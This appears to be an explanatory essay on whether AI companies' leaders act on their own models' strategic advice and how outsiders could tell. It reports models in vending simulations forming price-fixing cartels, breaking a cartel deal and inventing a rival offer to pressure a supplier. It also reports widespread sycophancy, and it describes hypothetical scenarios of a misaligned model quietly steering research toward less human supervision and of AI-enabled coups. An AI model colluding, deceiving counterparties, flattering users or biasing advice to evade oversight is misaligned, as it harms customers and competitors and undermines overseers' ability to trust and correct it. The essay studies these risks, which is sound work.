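Anthropic has tested letting a model make decisions for a real but tiny business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

The first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend experiment lasted about a month and lost money. Employees persuaded the AI shopkeeper to sell them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic says the AI also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Giving in to employees is the more relevant failure for managing a company, because department heads also argue for money they shouldn't get.

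In a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and put it under an "AI CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the weeks of losses ended. But this doesn't show that an AI chief executive is useful. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so the improvement could have come entirely from the better shopkeeper.

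#### The vending-machine competition

Andon Labs also runs simulations, which can test many models under the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed.

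On 24 July 2026, Andon Labs had Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compete with each other. The models could email one another and transfer money. They knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing a TechCrunch report).

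Suppose 300 customers a week buy from whichever machine is cheapest and split evenly when prices match. If every machine charges $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes $65. If Sol cheats by charging $2.14, Sol sells all 300 and makes $192, at least until the others cut their prices too. Whether this is a good strategy depends on how quickly the others react and whether Sol will need their cooperation again.

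Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round is too little to show that Sol is better at business than Opus 5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished highest with $11,182, but that figure appears to be Opus 5's average from the separate test without competitors.

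The trial shows that models can find profitable tactics without being told about them. But some of those tactics, such as price-fixing, would be useless or harmful to a real company because they are illegal in the United States and many other countries. An executive who asked for a pricing plan would want the model to reject price-fixing, but the simulation rewards the model when price-fixing succeeds.

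A well-behaved model can therefore get a lower score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models and also made less money. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, went back to some of the old tactics. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model inventing a rival offer to put pressure on a supplier. In other Andon Labs simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A company that chose an AI adviser by simulated earnings alone could easily end up with the model most likely to expose the company to lawsuits.

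### Choosing what to research

AI companies have more reason to ask their models about research than about vending machines. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could take a research question and decide for itself how to answer it. The test used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

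The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators on the study had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the human authors.

But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, even though they finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

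Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. A research director who accepted that conclusion might cancel a good project.

The agents were better at criticising their work than at improving it. A separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting the drafts in about fifteen rounds of review. It raised many of the objections the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that an executive might get more from asking a model what is wrong with a plan than from asking it to run the project. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

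These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that its best model chose a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time. A model could be good at choosing the next step in a session that a person has already set up, but poor at the larger task of deciding, two days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong. The rejections don't contradict Anthropic's R&D Automation Index either, since Claude can "lead" a task after a person has chosen the problem.

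Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 still needed people to direct long research projects. It can't show whether Astra or the unreleased models that followed it also need that direction.

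### Why strategic skill is hard to score

Companies make few big decisions, so it takes a long time to show that even a good adviser is good. Suppose every decision is a choice between two options, and a model picks the better one 60% of the time. A company would need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this record from coin-flipping at the usual level of statistical confidence. At five major decisions a year, that would take 30 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

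The results also arrive slowly. Anthropic's cloud agreements run for seven to ten years, so if Claude helped forecast how much computing power the company would need, nobody will know until the 2030s how good the whole forecast was. In the meantime, executives might be tempted to judge the advice by a successful product or a bad year that had unrelated causes.

Even then, they would see only the results of the option they chose. OpenAI cancelled Sora, for example, and no one can observe what would have happened if it had kept Sora and cancelled something else. If the company does well, the decision will look wise even if the alternative would have been better.

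Researchers can avoid some of these problems with simulations, which let them rerun the same eight years with different choices. But the simulation's designers decide what works. In the battery exercise, investment in the new technology eventually pays off if the player times it well. Real companies also bet on technologies that never become useful, and GPT-5's caution would look much better in a simulation of one of those bets.

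Human strategists are no easier to evaluate than models, so it is hard for a company to tell when a model has become better at strategy than its executives. The executives may end up trusting whichever adviser agrees with them, and models have a known tendency to flatter.

### What a private model might do better

Public tests may understate what a company's executives can get from their own models. The Kickstarter and battery experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have had models weeks or months before the public. In forecasting, six months of progress can be enough for a system to go from losing to the best humans to matching them.

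A company's internal data could matter as much as the model. The forecasting startup Mantic improves its system with specialised, paywalled datasets. An AI company has data that no startup can buy, including how customers use its products, the results of failed training runs and the real cost of serving each model. Someone using a public chatbot to judge whether OpenAI should cut its prices would have to guess all three.

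The company could also test a model on past company decisions. Forecasting startups give their systems only the information that existed before a past event, ask for a prediction and compare it with what happened. OpenAI could do the same for its earlier launches and compare the model's predictions with the internal forecasts it made at the time, provided the model's training data didn't reveal the results. It couldn't learn what would have happened if it had cancelled a launch, but it could learn whether the model predicted sales better than its finance department did. If the test went well, executives would have a strong reason to trust the model, and outsiders wouldn't be able to see that reason.

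More data doesn't always lead to better advice, though. The models in the Kickstarter test read short, tidy summaries, while a company's files contain old plans, duplicated figures and contradictory accounts from different departments. The Boston Consulting Group consultants went wrong on a case full of messy company data. A newer model should handle such files better than GPT-4 did, but executives who gave it all their files might find it harder to tell which document had caused a wrong answer.

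## How to tell from outside

Outsiders have occasionally learned how powerful people used chatbots at work, including the head of a games company and two politicians. None of them ran an AI developer, but the ways their chatbot use came to light suggest how outsiders might detect similar use at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Krafton's chief executive

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, for $500 million. It also promised an earn-out, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025 Krafton's finance team expected the sequel, Subnautica 2, to trigger an earn-out of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought his company had overpaid and worried about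 looking like a "pushover".

According to Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, an opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery, a colleague warned Kim on 2 June that if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the earn-out and might face a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earn-out would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or else take over the studio.

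ChatGPT then produced a strategy in case there was no deal, under which Krafton would present itself as protecting quality and the fans' trust, lock down the game's publishing rights on the online shop Steam, and prepare materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website without telling the studio, kept control of Steam, and sent the founders a legal letter. On 1 July it dismissed the studio's three leaders. The court ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the earn-out period, and left damages for later.

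Here a chief executive asked a model for recommendations on a strategic decision, and his company mostly carried them out. No comparable case involving the head of an AI developer is publicly known. But it is hard to say how much ChatGPT changed what Krafton did. Kim already wanted to avoid the payment. Krafton's head of strategy circulated a draft announcement addressed to fans on 4 June, at about the time Kim got ChatGPT's strategy, so ChatGPT may have recommended a fan campaign that Krafton was already planning. When ChatGPT's first answer matched his colleague's warning, Kim didn't accept it.

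Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The court could still reconstruct much of what happened because he had complained to one colleague on Slack about ChatGPT's answer and shared the strategy with another. If he had kept the answers to himself, the court might have found nothing.

### Two politicians

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told PoliticsHome that he often talked with ChatGPT. A New Scientist reporter read the interview and asked Kyle's department for his chat history under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to information that public bodies hold.

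The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at first refused the request, explaining in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the file mixed his personal and official chats and that separating them would exceed the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested a narrower request, and a month later released *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), which contains seven official prompts.

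Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. Only one question, about why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, was close to policy. ChatGPT listed ten reasons and then proposed government grants, training programmes and other measures, so a minister who asks only for an explanation can end up reading recommendations as well.

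The department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice Kyle received from officials, according to UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025). The released chats show what Kyle read but not what he did afterwards, so they can't confirm or refute the department's claim.

Later requests were mostly less successful. In *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), the same department refused a wider release of ministers' chatbot records. New Scientist reports that researchers in other countries tried to copy its request, but many failed as governments relied more on legal exemptions.

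Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, volunteered that he used AI in his work. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that he told the newspaper Dagens industri he used it "quite often", if only for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency citing the Guardian, adds that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and that his spokesman said no sensitive information went into them. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree on the substance. Kristersson was describing analysis, and neither account names a decision that it affected.

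### Which of these routes reaches an AI company?

Freedom-of-information law applies to public authorities, so outsiders can't use it to get records directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, confirms that prompts and answers can fall under the law when staff at a public authority use AI for work. A request to a public authority might turn up an email an AI company sent to a minister, but it couldn't compel the company to hand over its chief executive's AI chats.

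Interviews can provide evidence about any company, as Kristersson's did about his government. But the people who know the answer choose what to reveal, and they face no penalty for being vague.

A lawsuit can force a private company to produce internal messages and make its chief executive testify, but this helps outsiders only if the dispute involves the decision they want to know about. The employees suing Meta over its layoffs have reason to ask how the company chose whom to dismiss, but no obvious reason to ask whether a model helped Zuckerberg choose Meta's next product.

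### Signs in public

#### Statements and posts

If a chief executive said, "I planned to launch in November, our new model advised me to wait, and I waited," that would be good evidence that the executive had used an unreleased model and taken its advice. Public statements are usually much vaguer. Neither Nadella's remark that he thinks with AI nor Kristersson's remark about second opinions mentions a specific decision.

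Someone's general enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that they even use it. New Scientist reports that Feryal Clark, then Britain's minister for AI, had spoken of ChatGPT's benefits, but the response to a request in April 2025 showed that she had never used it in her official capacity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the same of all its ministers except Kyle. An AI executive who calls a model brilliant may likewise leave others to use it.

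A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. Altman said that OpenAI brings in experts on doing business in the Gulf, although he had a strong commercial reason to say that it asks its own models. This makes his remark more credible, at least for October 2025.

Posts by staff can be more specific, because they work with the models every day. Their posts can also reveal that a company was using a model before its release, as Sottiaux's post about Astra did. But most staff don't attend the meetings where management sets strategy.

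#### Early shipping and unusual success

An outsider can't tell from launch dates alone why a company repeatedly launches products ahead of schedule. The company may be getting good advice from its AI. Simpler possible explanations are that its engineers are working faster with AI, that it set cautious dates or cut testing, or that managers brought launches forward because a competitor surprised them.

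Unusual success can also come from luck. Suppose ten companies each make five major decisions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance that at least one company gets all five right is about 27%. Journalists would probably ask how that company succeeded, and its executives might sincerely credit the AI they had consulted.

Success also tends to come from having a strong model to sell. A company with the best model would probably gain customers even if its executives planned badly. An outsider would have to separate the quality of the decisions from the quality of the product before using success as evidence of good advice from the AI, and that is difficult even for people who can see the company's accounts.

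The pattern of a company's decisions might be more informative than their results. If the company began making choices that surprised experienced people in the industry, and those choices kept working, one explanation would be that it was taking advice from its own AI systems. But a new head of product could just as easily be the reason, and outsiders often learn about new hires late.

#### Computing power kept for internal use

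An outsider could try to estimate how much computing power a company has and subtract what it needs to serve customers. A large remainder would suggest heavy internal use, though much of it would go to training new models and running experiments. The calculation also requires figures that companies rarely publish, such as how much computing power each answer takes.

Even a perfect estimate of a developer's internal computing use would reveal almost nothing about whether its managers take advice from AI, because advice uses so few tokens. A rise in internal computing use can be a sign of automated research, but a chief executive could consult a model constantly without noticeably affecting the company's data centres.

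#### Prose that sounds like AI

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases was attributable to language models by late 2024. Their method estimates the share across a large collection of documents and doesn't identify which documents a model wrote. The estimate covers companies in general and is now two years old.

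Evidence that AI wrote an announcement doesn't show that AI made the decision behind it, so it can't establish that AI makes a quarter of corporate decisions. A product manager may decide on a price without AI and then have a chatbot write the announcement. Another may follow a chatbot's advice on the price and announce it in their own words. Searching for stock phrases would flag only the first manager's announcement, even though only the second manager used AI to make the decision.

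At Krafton, Kim suggested that ChatGPT draft the message to fans, and ChatGPT's strategy also recommended a public appeal. A reader who noticed AI-sounding prose in such a message would have had some reason to suspect that Krafton used a chatbot, but no way of knowing that the chatbot had also advised the company to lock the studio out of Steam.

Internal documents would be somewhat better evidence than press releases, because people write them before the decision. If a planning memo lists three options in a model's typical style, a model may have suggested them or only tidied up someone's notes. Earlier drafts or the prompt would show which.

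### Signs that come from inside

#### Leaks

A leak can establish all three claims if it includes the right documents. For example, an employee might give a reporter the chat in which an executive asked an unreleased model about a product, and the executive's plan from the day before the chat. An unsupported statement that "the AI runs everything here" would be much weaker evidence, partly because people inside and outside AI companies often exaggerate.

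Leaks so far have mostly been about subjects such as safety and layoffs. The only one about how a chief executive uses AI is the Wall Street Journal's report on Zuckerberg's CEO agent.

It isn't surprising that nobody has leaked more. Employees take risks to expose something they think is wrong, and a chief financial officer who asks a model to compare two budgets is doing nothing scandalous. Few people would know about it anyway. Buck and Anders say in a Redwood Research blog post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, and presumably far more people knew about o1 than would know about an executive's chat with a model.

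#### Court disclosure

Court records are among the strongest evidence an outsider is likely to see, because they can include private messages. In Krafton's case, the records linked ChatGPT's recommendations to the company's actions a few days or weeks later. The court could also question the people involved and compare their testimony with what they had written.

AI prompts may become evidence in lawsuits. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's commentary on the decision, warns executives that their direct use of AI may not be privileged (protected from disclosure in court) if it doesn't involve legal advice from counsel. In response, a company might involve its lawyers when executives consult a model about a sensitive decision, or tell executives not to use one. Either response could reduce what outsiders learn from future lawsuits.

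The records also come late. Krafton made its plans in June 2025, and the court published its opinion in March 2026, even though the trial was expedited. In AI, nine months is long enough for an unreleased model to be released and then replaced. Cases can also settle before anyone testifies. So the lack of court evidence that executives at OpenAI or Anthropic ask models for advice is only very weak evidence that they don't.

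#### Access for outside assessors

An outside assessor with access to a company could look for this evidence without waiting for a scandal or a lawsuit. The assessor could choose twenty recent product decisions, read the memos and chats behind each, and ask the people involved what they had preferred before they consulted a model. The assessor, not the company, would have to choose the decisions, because the company could leave out awkward ones.

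Access granted for another purpose is less useful. METR's assessment at Anthropic, for example, was about the speed of research. An assessor checking safety tests could likewise spend a year at a company without seeing any files on pricing. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see more, depending on what they are allowed to examine and publish.

An assessor would also depend on the company's records. If executives consult a model in chats that the company deletes after a week, an assessor with full access to the archive still couldn't read them. Interviews would help, but they would depend on people's memories of why they made a choice.

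### A worked example

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether recommendations from a company's model regularly shape the company's product plans, and starts at even odds. The numbers that follow are invented and show only how much different kinds of evidence can matter.

Suppose a model's recommendations regularly shape product plans at 500 of 1,000 companies. If each of those 500 has a 0.5 chance of shipping early, about 250 will. If the chance is 0.4 at the other companies, where engineers also work faster with AI, about 200 of them will ship early too. The model therefore shapes plans at 250 of the 450 companies that ship early, so seeing a company ship early raises an outsider's estimate that the model shapes its plans from 50% to about 56%.

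The same calculation applies to a decision memo that cites the model's recommendation. Suppose an assessor who reads a sample of planning documents has a 0.3 chance of finding such a memo if the claim is true and a 0.01 chance if it is false.

| What the outsider learns | Companies where the claim is true | Companies where it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ships early | 250 of 500 | 200 of 500 | About 56% |
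| The assessor finds a memo citing the model's recommendation | 150 of 500 | 5 of 500 | About 97% |
| Nobody has leaked anything about it | 450 of 500 | 490 of 500 | About 48% |

The memo is strong evidence because a memo like it would be rare if the claim were false. Early shipping is common whether or not the claim is true, so it changes the estimate by only six percentage points. The absence of leaks changes it by two points, because leaks about AI advice would be uncommon even at companies where the claim was true.

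The assessor would find no memo in the sample at 350 companies where the claim is true and 495 where it is false, so finding none would lower the claim's probability to about 41%. A thorough search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against the claim than years without a leak.

The result depends on the outsider's initial estimate. Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true would move to about 12% after seeing early shipping and about 77% after seeing the memo. After the memo, they would still disagree with someone who started at 50%, but both would think the claim more likely than not.

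A memo is also weaker evidence if its author had a reason to exaggerate the AI's role. At a company that rewards staff for using AI, a manager might make a decision, then ask the model to endorse it and cite the answer to look up to date. If this practice meant that the chance of finding such a memo when the claim is false was 0.1 rather than 0.01, the memo would raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 75%. An assessor should therefore give such memos less weight at Meta, where performance reviews reward the use of AI.

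Several weak signs can add up, but only if they have different causes. Suppose the company also has an unusually successful year, and this sign has the same probabilities as early shipping. If the two are independent, they raise the estimate from 50% to about 61%. But faster engineering could easily produce both the early launch and the good year, and then the second sign adds little. Faster engineering could also explain a staff post about productivity and a rise in internal computing power. An outsider who counts all of these separately could become very confident that a model gives strategic advice when the company's staff are only writing code faster.

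### Why insiders may not know either

Employees of an AI company see things that outsiders don't, but they may know little about how its leaders make decisions. Buck and Anders estimate that working inside an AI company would tell a well-connected safety researcher about as much as seeing what outsiders will know in two and a half months. They call this an uncertain guess, though it is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. They also think that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the knowledge gap between such a researcher and the chief executive.

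The estimate covers information that would help make AI safer, such as training methods and what new models can do. What employees still don't know could easily include who advises the chief executive. Companies restrict some information to particular teams, and a researcher who knows how a model learned to write proofs may not know whether the finance department uses it. Employees also rely on rumours about competitors, so someone at Anthropic may know little more about Altman's habits than an outsider does.

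#### Private chats and missing logs

When an executive asks a chatbot for advice instead of a colleague, there may be no witness, only a private record that the executive can delete, as Kim did. Colleagues may see the decision and hear a convincing argument for it without learning that the argument came from a model. If three executives separately ask the same model and arrive at a meeting with the same view, they may mistake this for independent agreement.

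A company may not have a complete record of how its staff use its models, and *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that outsiders should assume it can't see all of this use unless it says otherwise. The essay calls for companies to log all internal use of frontier models and examine the logs for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents does part of this, but it isn't designed to count how often a manager follows Claude's advice.

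The British government has had the same problem with Redbox, an internal chatbot. Thousands of civil servants used it, but departments said they kept no record of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, the law firm's data-protection specialist, said this surprised him. Without those records, a minister's office would have had to rely on people's memories to find out how often Redbox had influenced a policy.

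Even a complete log might not show what each conversation was for. An executive might ask a model to "compare these two launch plans" to make a decision, to prepare for a meeting about a decision already made, or just to test the model. OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, so companies can attempt this kind of classification. But someone would have to extend it to executives' chats, and the executives might not want colleagues reading them.

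Personal and official use can also overlap. Kyle's department had to separate his private chats from his work ones, and Altman has said he talks to ChatGPT about both family and work. An assessor who asked for a chief executive's complete chat history would probably meet resistance, for good privacy reasons. If the executive or an assistant removed the personal chats first, the assessor would have to trust that they hadn't also removed embarrassing ones.

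#### Misjudging one's own reliance

People can be wrong about how much they rely on a model even when they answer honestly. Suppose a product manager asks a model which of two plans is better and agrees with its answer. A month later, the manager may remember having preferred that plan from the start. Unless the manager wrote down a preference before asking, no one can check whether that memory is accurate.

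Others may overstate how much they rely on AI. An employee whose company celebrates AI might credit a model with an idea from a lunch conversation. Kyle said in an interview that he often talked to ChatGPT, but his department found only seven official prompts from roughly his first seven months in office. He may have been thinking mostly of private chats, so this doesn't prove that he exaggerated. But anyone who took the interview to mean that ChatGPT was helping to write Britain's technology policy would have badly misjudged what the records contained.

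Professional pride, however, can lead executives to understate their reliance on AI. Because they are paid to set strategy, they may describe a model as a research assistant when it supplied the plan. Researchers who survey executives about their reliance therefore need to ask about particular decisions and compare the answers with documents.

### Reasons to boast and reasons to hide

AI companies boast about their own use of AI partly because they sell it. A story about an extraordinary model that only employees can use may also help attract staff and investors.

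AI developers also have reasons to hide their use of AI for these decisions. A company that believes its model gives excellent strategic advice would not want competitors to know what it asks the model. If the advice turns out badly, executives may have to explain to a court or shareholders why they followed it. If a company admitted to following a model's plan, it might also look as though nobody was responsible for the plan.

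Whether a company discloses its use of AI probably depends on the decision. It gains little by hiding that an agent checks invoices, and may sell more agents by announcing it. It risks much more by announcing that a model recommended layoffs or a shorter safety test. So we should expect companies to publish many examples of AI in office work and few of AI in strategic decisions, even if their executives used it for both.

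The shortage of strategic examples in company blogs is weak evidence that executives don't consult AI on strategy, and the many stories about productivity are similarly weak evidence that they do. Specific accounts that a company did not want to publish, such as the messages in the Krafton case, are stronger evidence than a large number of such examples or stories.

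## What could go wrong if the models' advice counts

If the leaders of AI companies act on their models' advice, one company could gain too much power, or its decisions could drift in a direction nobody chose. Leaders could also stop understanding their own plans, and competing companies could all make the same mistake. There is no public example of any of this at an AI developer. The arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios and on experiments with people who don't run AI companies.

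### A lead that grows in private

Stix and colleagues describe how a company could pull far ahead without outsiders noticing. In their example, better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a third each year. Once the company uses a powerful model for its own research, they cut it to a ninth, which is two years' normal progress in one. The company then uses the improved model to speed up its research again, and the cycle repeats.

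This was hypothetical when they published it in 2025. METR later estimated that Anthropic's speed-up was also about a doubling, though on a different measure, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic gave METR access. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could otherwise hide such a speed-up, since it would come from software and wouldn't require the huge data centres that usually reveal growth.

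The company could then use its AI workforce to enter other industries. Big Technology points out that established software companies are struggling with old products and organisational structures that are hard to change, so they might not compete strongly. *Move 37 in the Boardroom* (Liberty, 2026) adds that AI companies don't pay a profit margin to use their own models, so they can afford to put far more agents on a business problem than a customer could.

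Advice plays the largest part in a scenario where one executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They might first ask it how to beat a competitor, then how to win over a regulator, and eventually how to control a government. Stix and colleagues think this could be deliberate or begin as harmless mission creep. Without AI, an executive who tried this would need lawyers, analysts and lobbyists, any of whom might refuse or talk to a reporter.

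*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about exclusive access. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that need. If only a handful of people have a model that is excellent at strategy, persuasion and hacking, everyone else lacks an equally good model to help them detect the group's plans or respond to them. At Anthropic, where the co-founders control most stockholder votes, such a group could also have much of the formal authority it needed to act on the model's advice.

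The main reason to doubt that a developer could turn better advice into control of an industry, let alone a country, is that leads are usually short. Epoch AI ranks models with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, but the 17 models that took the lead between then and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Public rankings can miss a private lead, however, because Epoch AI measures leads from one release date to the next. Suppose Company A releases a model, and Company B releases a slightly better one seven weeks later. The ranking shows A leading for seven weeks. But if A's staff had their model for 20 weeks before its release and B's staff had theirs for only two, A was 25 weeks ahead. If A's staff had theirs for two weeks and B's staff had theirs for 20, B was 11 weeks ahead, even though the ranking showed A leading.

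The median also counts each model's lead separately, even when the next leader comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. A short lead may also be enough for a single decision, such as whether to sign a ten-year contract, because the executive needs the best advice only on the day of the decision.

Some evidence suggests that private models haven't given their owners remarkable foresight. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed its own revenue and user targets, and adds that even AI companies can't accurately project their growth. But that was in April, before Astra, and a company that forecasts badly can still forecast better than its competitors.

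A company with a short lead can also gain influence by choosing who else gets the model. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this a new form of power. For example, a bank that got a model six weeks before its competitors would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the developer.

### Advice that always leans the same way

Stix and colleagues also consider a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's. It could make thousands of tiny changes at once, gradually altering how people make decisions and what information reaches them. The changes might look natural and even helpful to the people involved.

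Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 times a year which of two equally promising $100,000 experiments to run. In every pair, one experiment would help future models work with less human supervision. An unbiased adviser would choose that one about 500 times. If the model chooses it 550 times, it has moved $5 million a year towards less supervised AI. Each recommendation is still easy to defend, because the two experiments were equally promising.

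A reviewer could find this pattern, since about 800 such choices are usually enough to tell 55% from 50%. But the reviewer would have to think of sorting the experiments by how much supervision they remove. By contrast, one person reading one transcript can see that something is wrong if an agent deletes its own logs.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". No one knows whether a hidden aim has ever biased a company's decisions in this way. Researchers have much better evidence of flattery, which can also push many decisions in the same direction.

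Models learn to flatter when they are trained on people's ratings, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

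A flattering model would favour whatever a company's boss already wants. If a chief executive likes to launch early, the model's answers about testing, staffing and prices might favour early launches. The chief executive might also be the last person to notice this bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

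Some models are more sycophantic than others. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models 30 management problems, ranging from strategy to daily operations. When a manager's instructions rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it and others tended to go along. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found only low to modest drops in performance on financial tasks when users disputed a correct answer.

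Managers can protect themselves by comparing models and checking results. According to Axios, business customers already avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch. This also makes it easy to get a second opinion. A manager can also ask the same model twice, claiming to prefer a November launch the first time and a December launch the second. If the recommendation changes with the claim, the model is flattering the manager. *The Price of Agreement* uses a similar test, comparing a model's answers with and without information about the user.

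People may benefit from a flattering adviser even without these precautions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet on average they moved away from that leaning. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further towards what they already favoured.

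The likely explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, participants moved away from their initial leanings less, but they still didn't become more extreme than people who had no chatbot. This is the best evidence against the worry about flattery. But an executive who has spent a year on a plan may be harder to persuade than someone who formed a preference a minute ago. The experiment also tested separate decisions, so it can't show what happens when one adviser influences hundreds of connected ones.

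Checking results works best for small decisions. A research team can run a sample of the experiments that the model rejected and find out within days whether it was wrong, but nobody can test a merger this way. Comparing models helps less if they share a bias, and all the leading ones tend to flatter users.

### Plans that executives can't assess

In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake. Liberty wonders what would happen if a company's AI gave business advice that looked just as mistaken. It might advise paying what looks like an absurd price for electricity because it expects a shortage no one else has noticed. Observers could judge AlphaGo's move within hours, once the game ended, but a $100 billion infrastructure deal can take years to judge.

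A board that rejected every AI-generated plan it couldn't understand would lose the most original advice. If it approved such plans on trust, it couldn't tell a brilliant plan from a bad one, and the directors would still be responsible for a decision they couldn't explain.

Plans can also become too long to read. Liberty describes an experiment by the management professor Ethan Mollick in which a lead AI agent tried to stop other agents from gaming their evaluations. The lead agent wrote an 87,500-word compliance manual in twelve days. At 250 words a minute, an executive would need almost six hours to read it.

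A short plan may rest on unstated guesses. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that models often answer ambiguous questions confidently instead of pointing out the ambiguity. Asked to plan a launch "for our main market", a model might assume this means the United States when the executive means banks. In their experiment, the advice improved when people resolved such ambiguities first, but a company needs people who understand the business well enough to do that.

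People who can judge a model's plans could become scarce. Managers who no longer write plans get less practice at judging them, and junior staff may never learn how. The security engineer at Anthropic who spotted a danger in one of Claude's clever proposals needed long experience to see it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research suggesting that AI can raise productivity in the short run while reducing later gains, but there is little evidence about executives.

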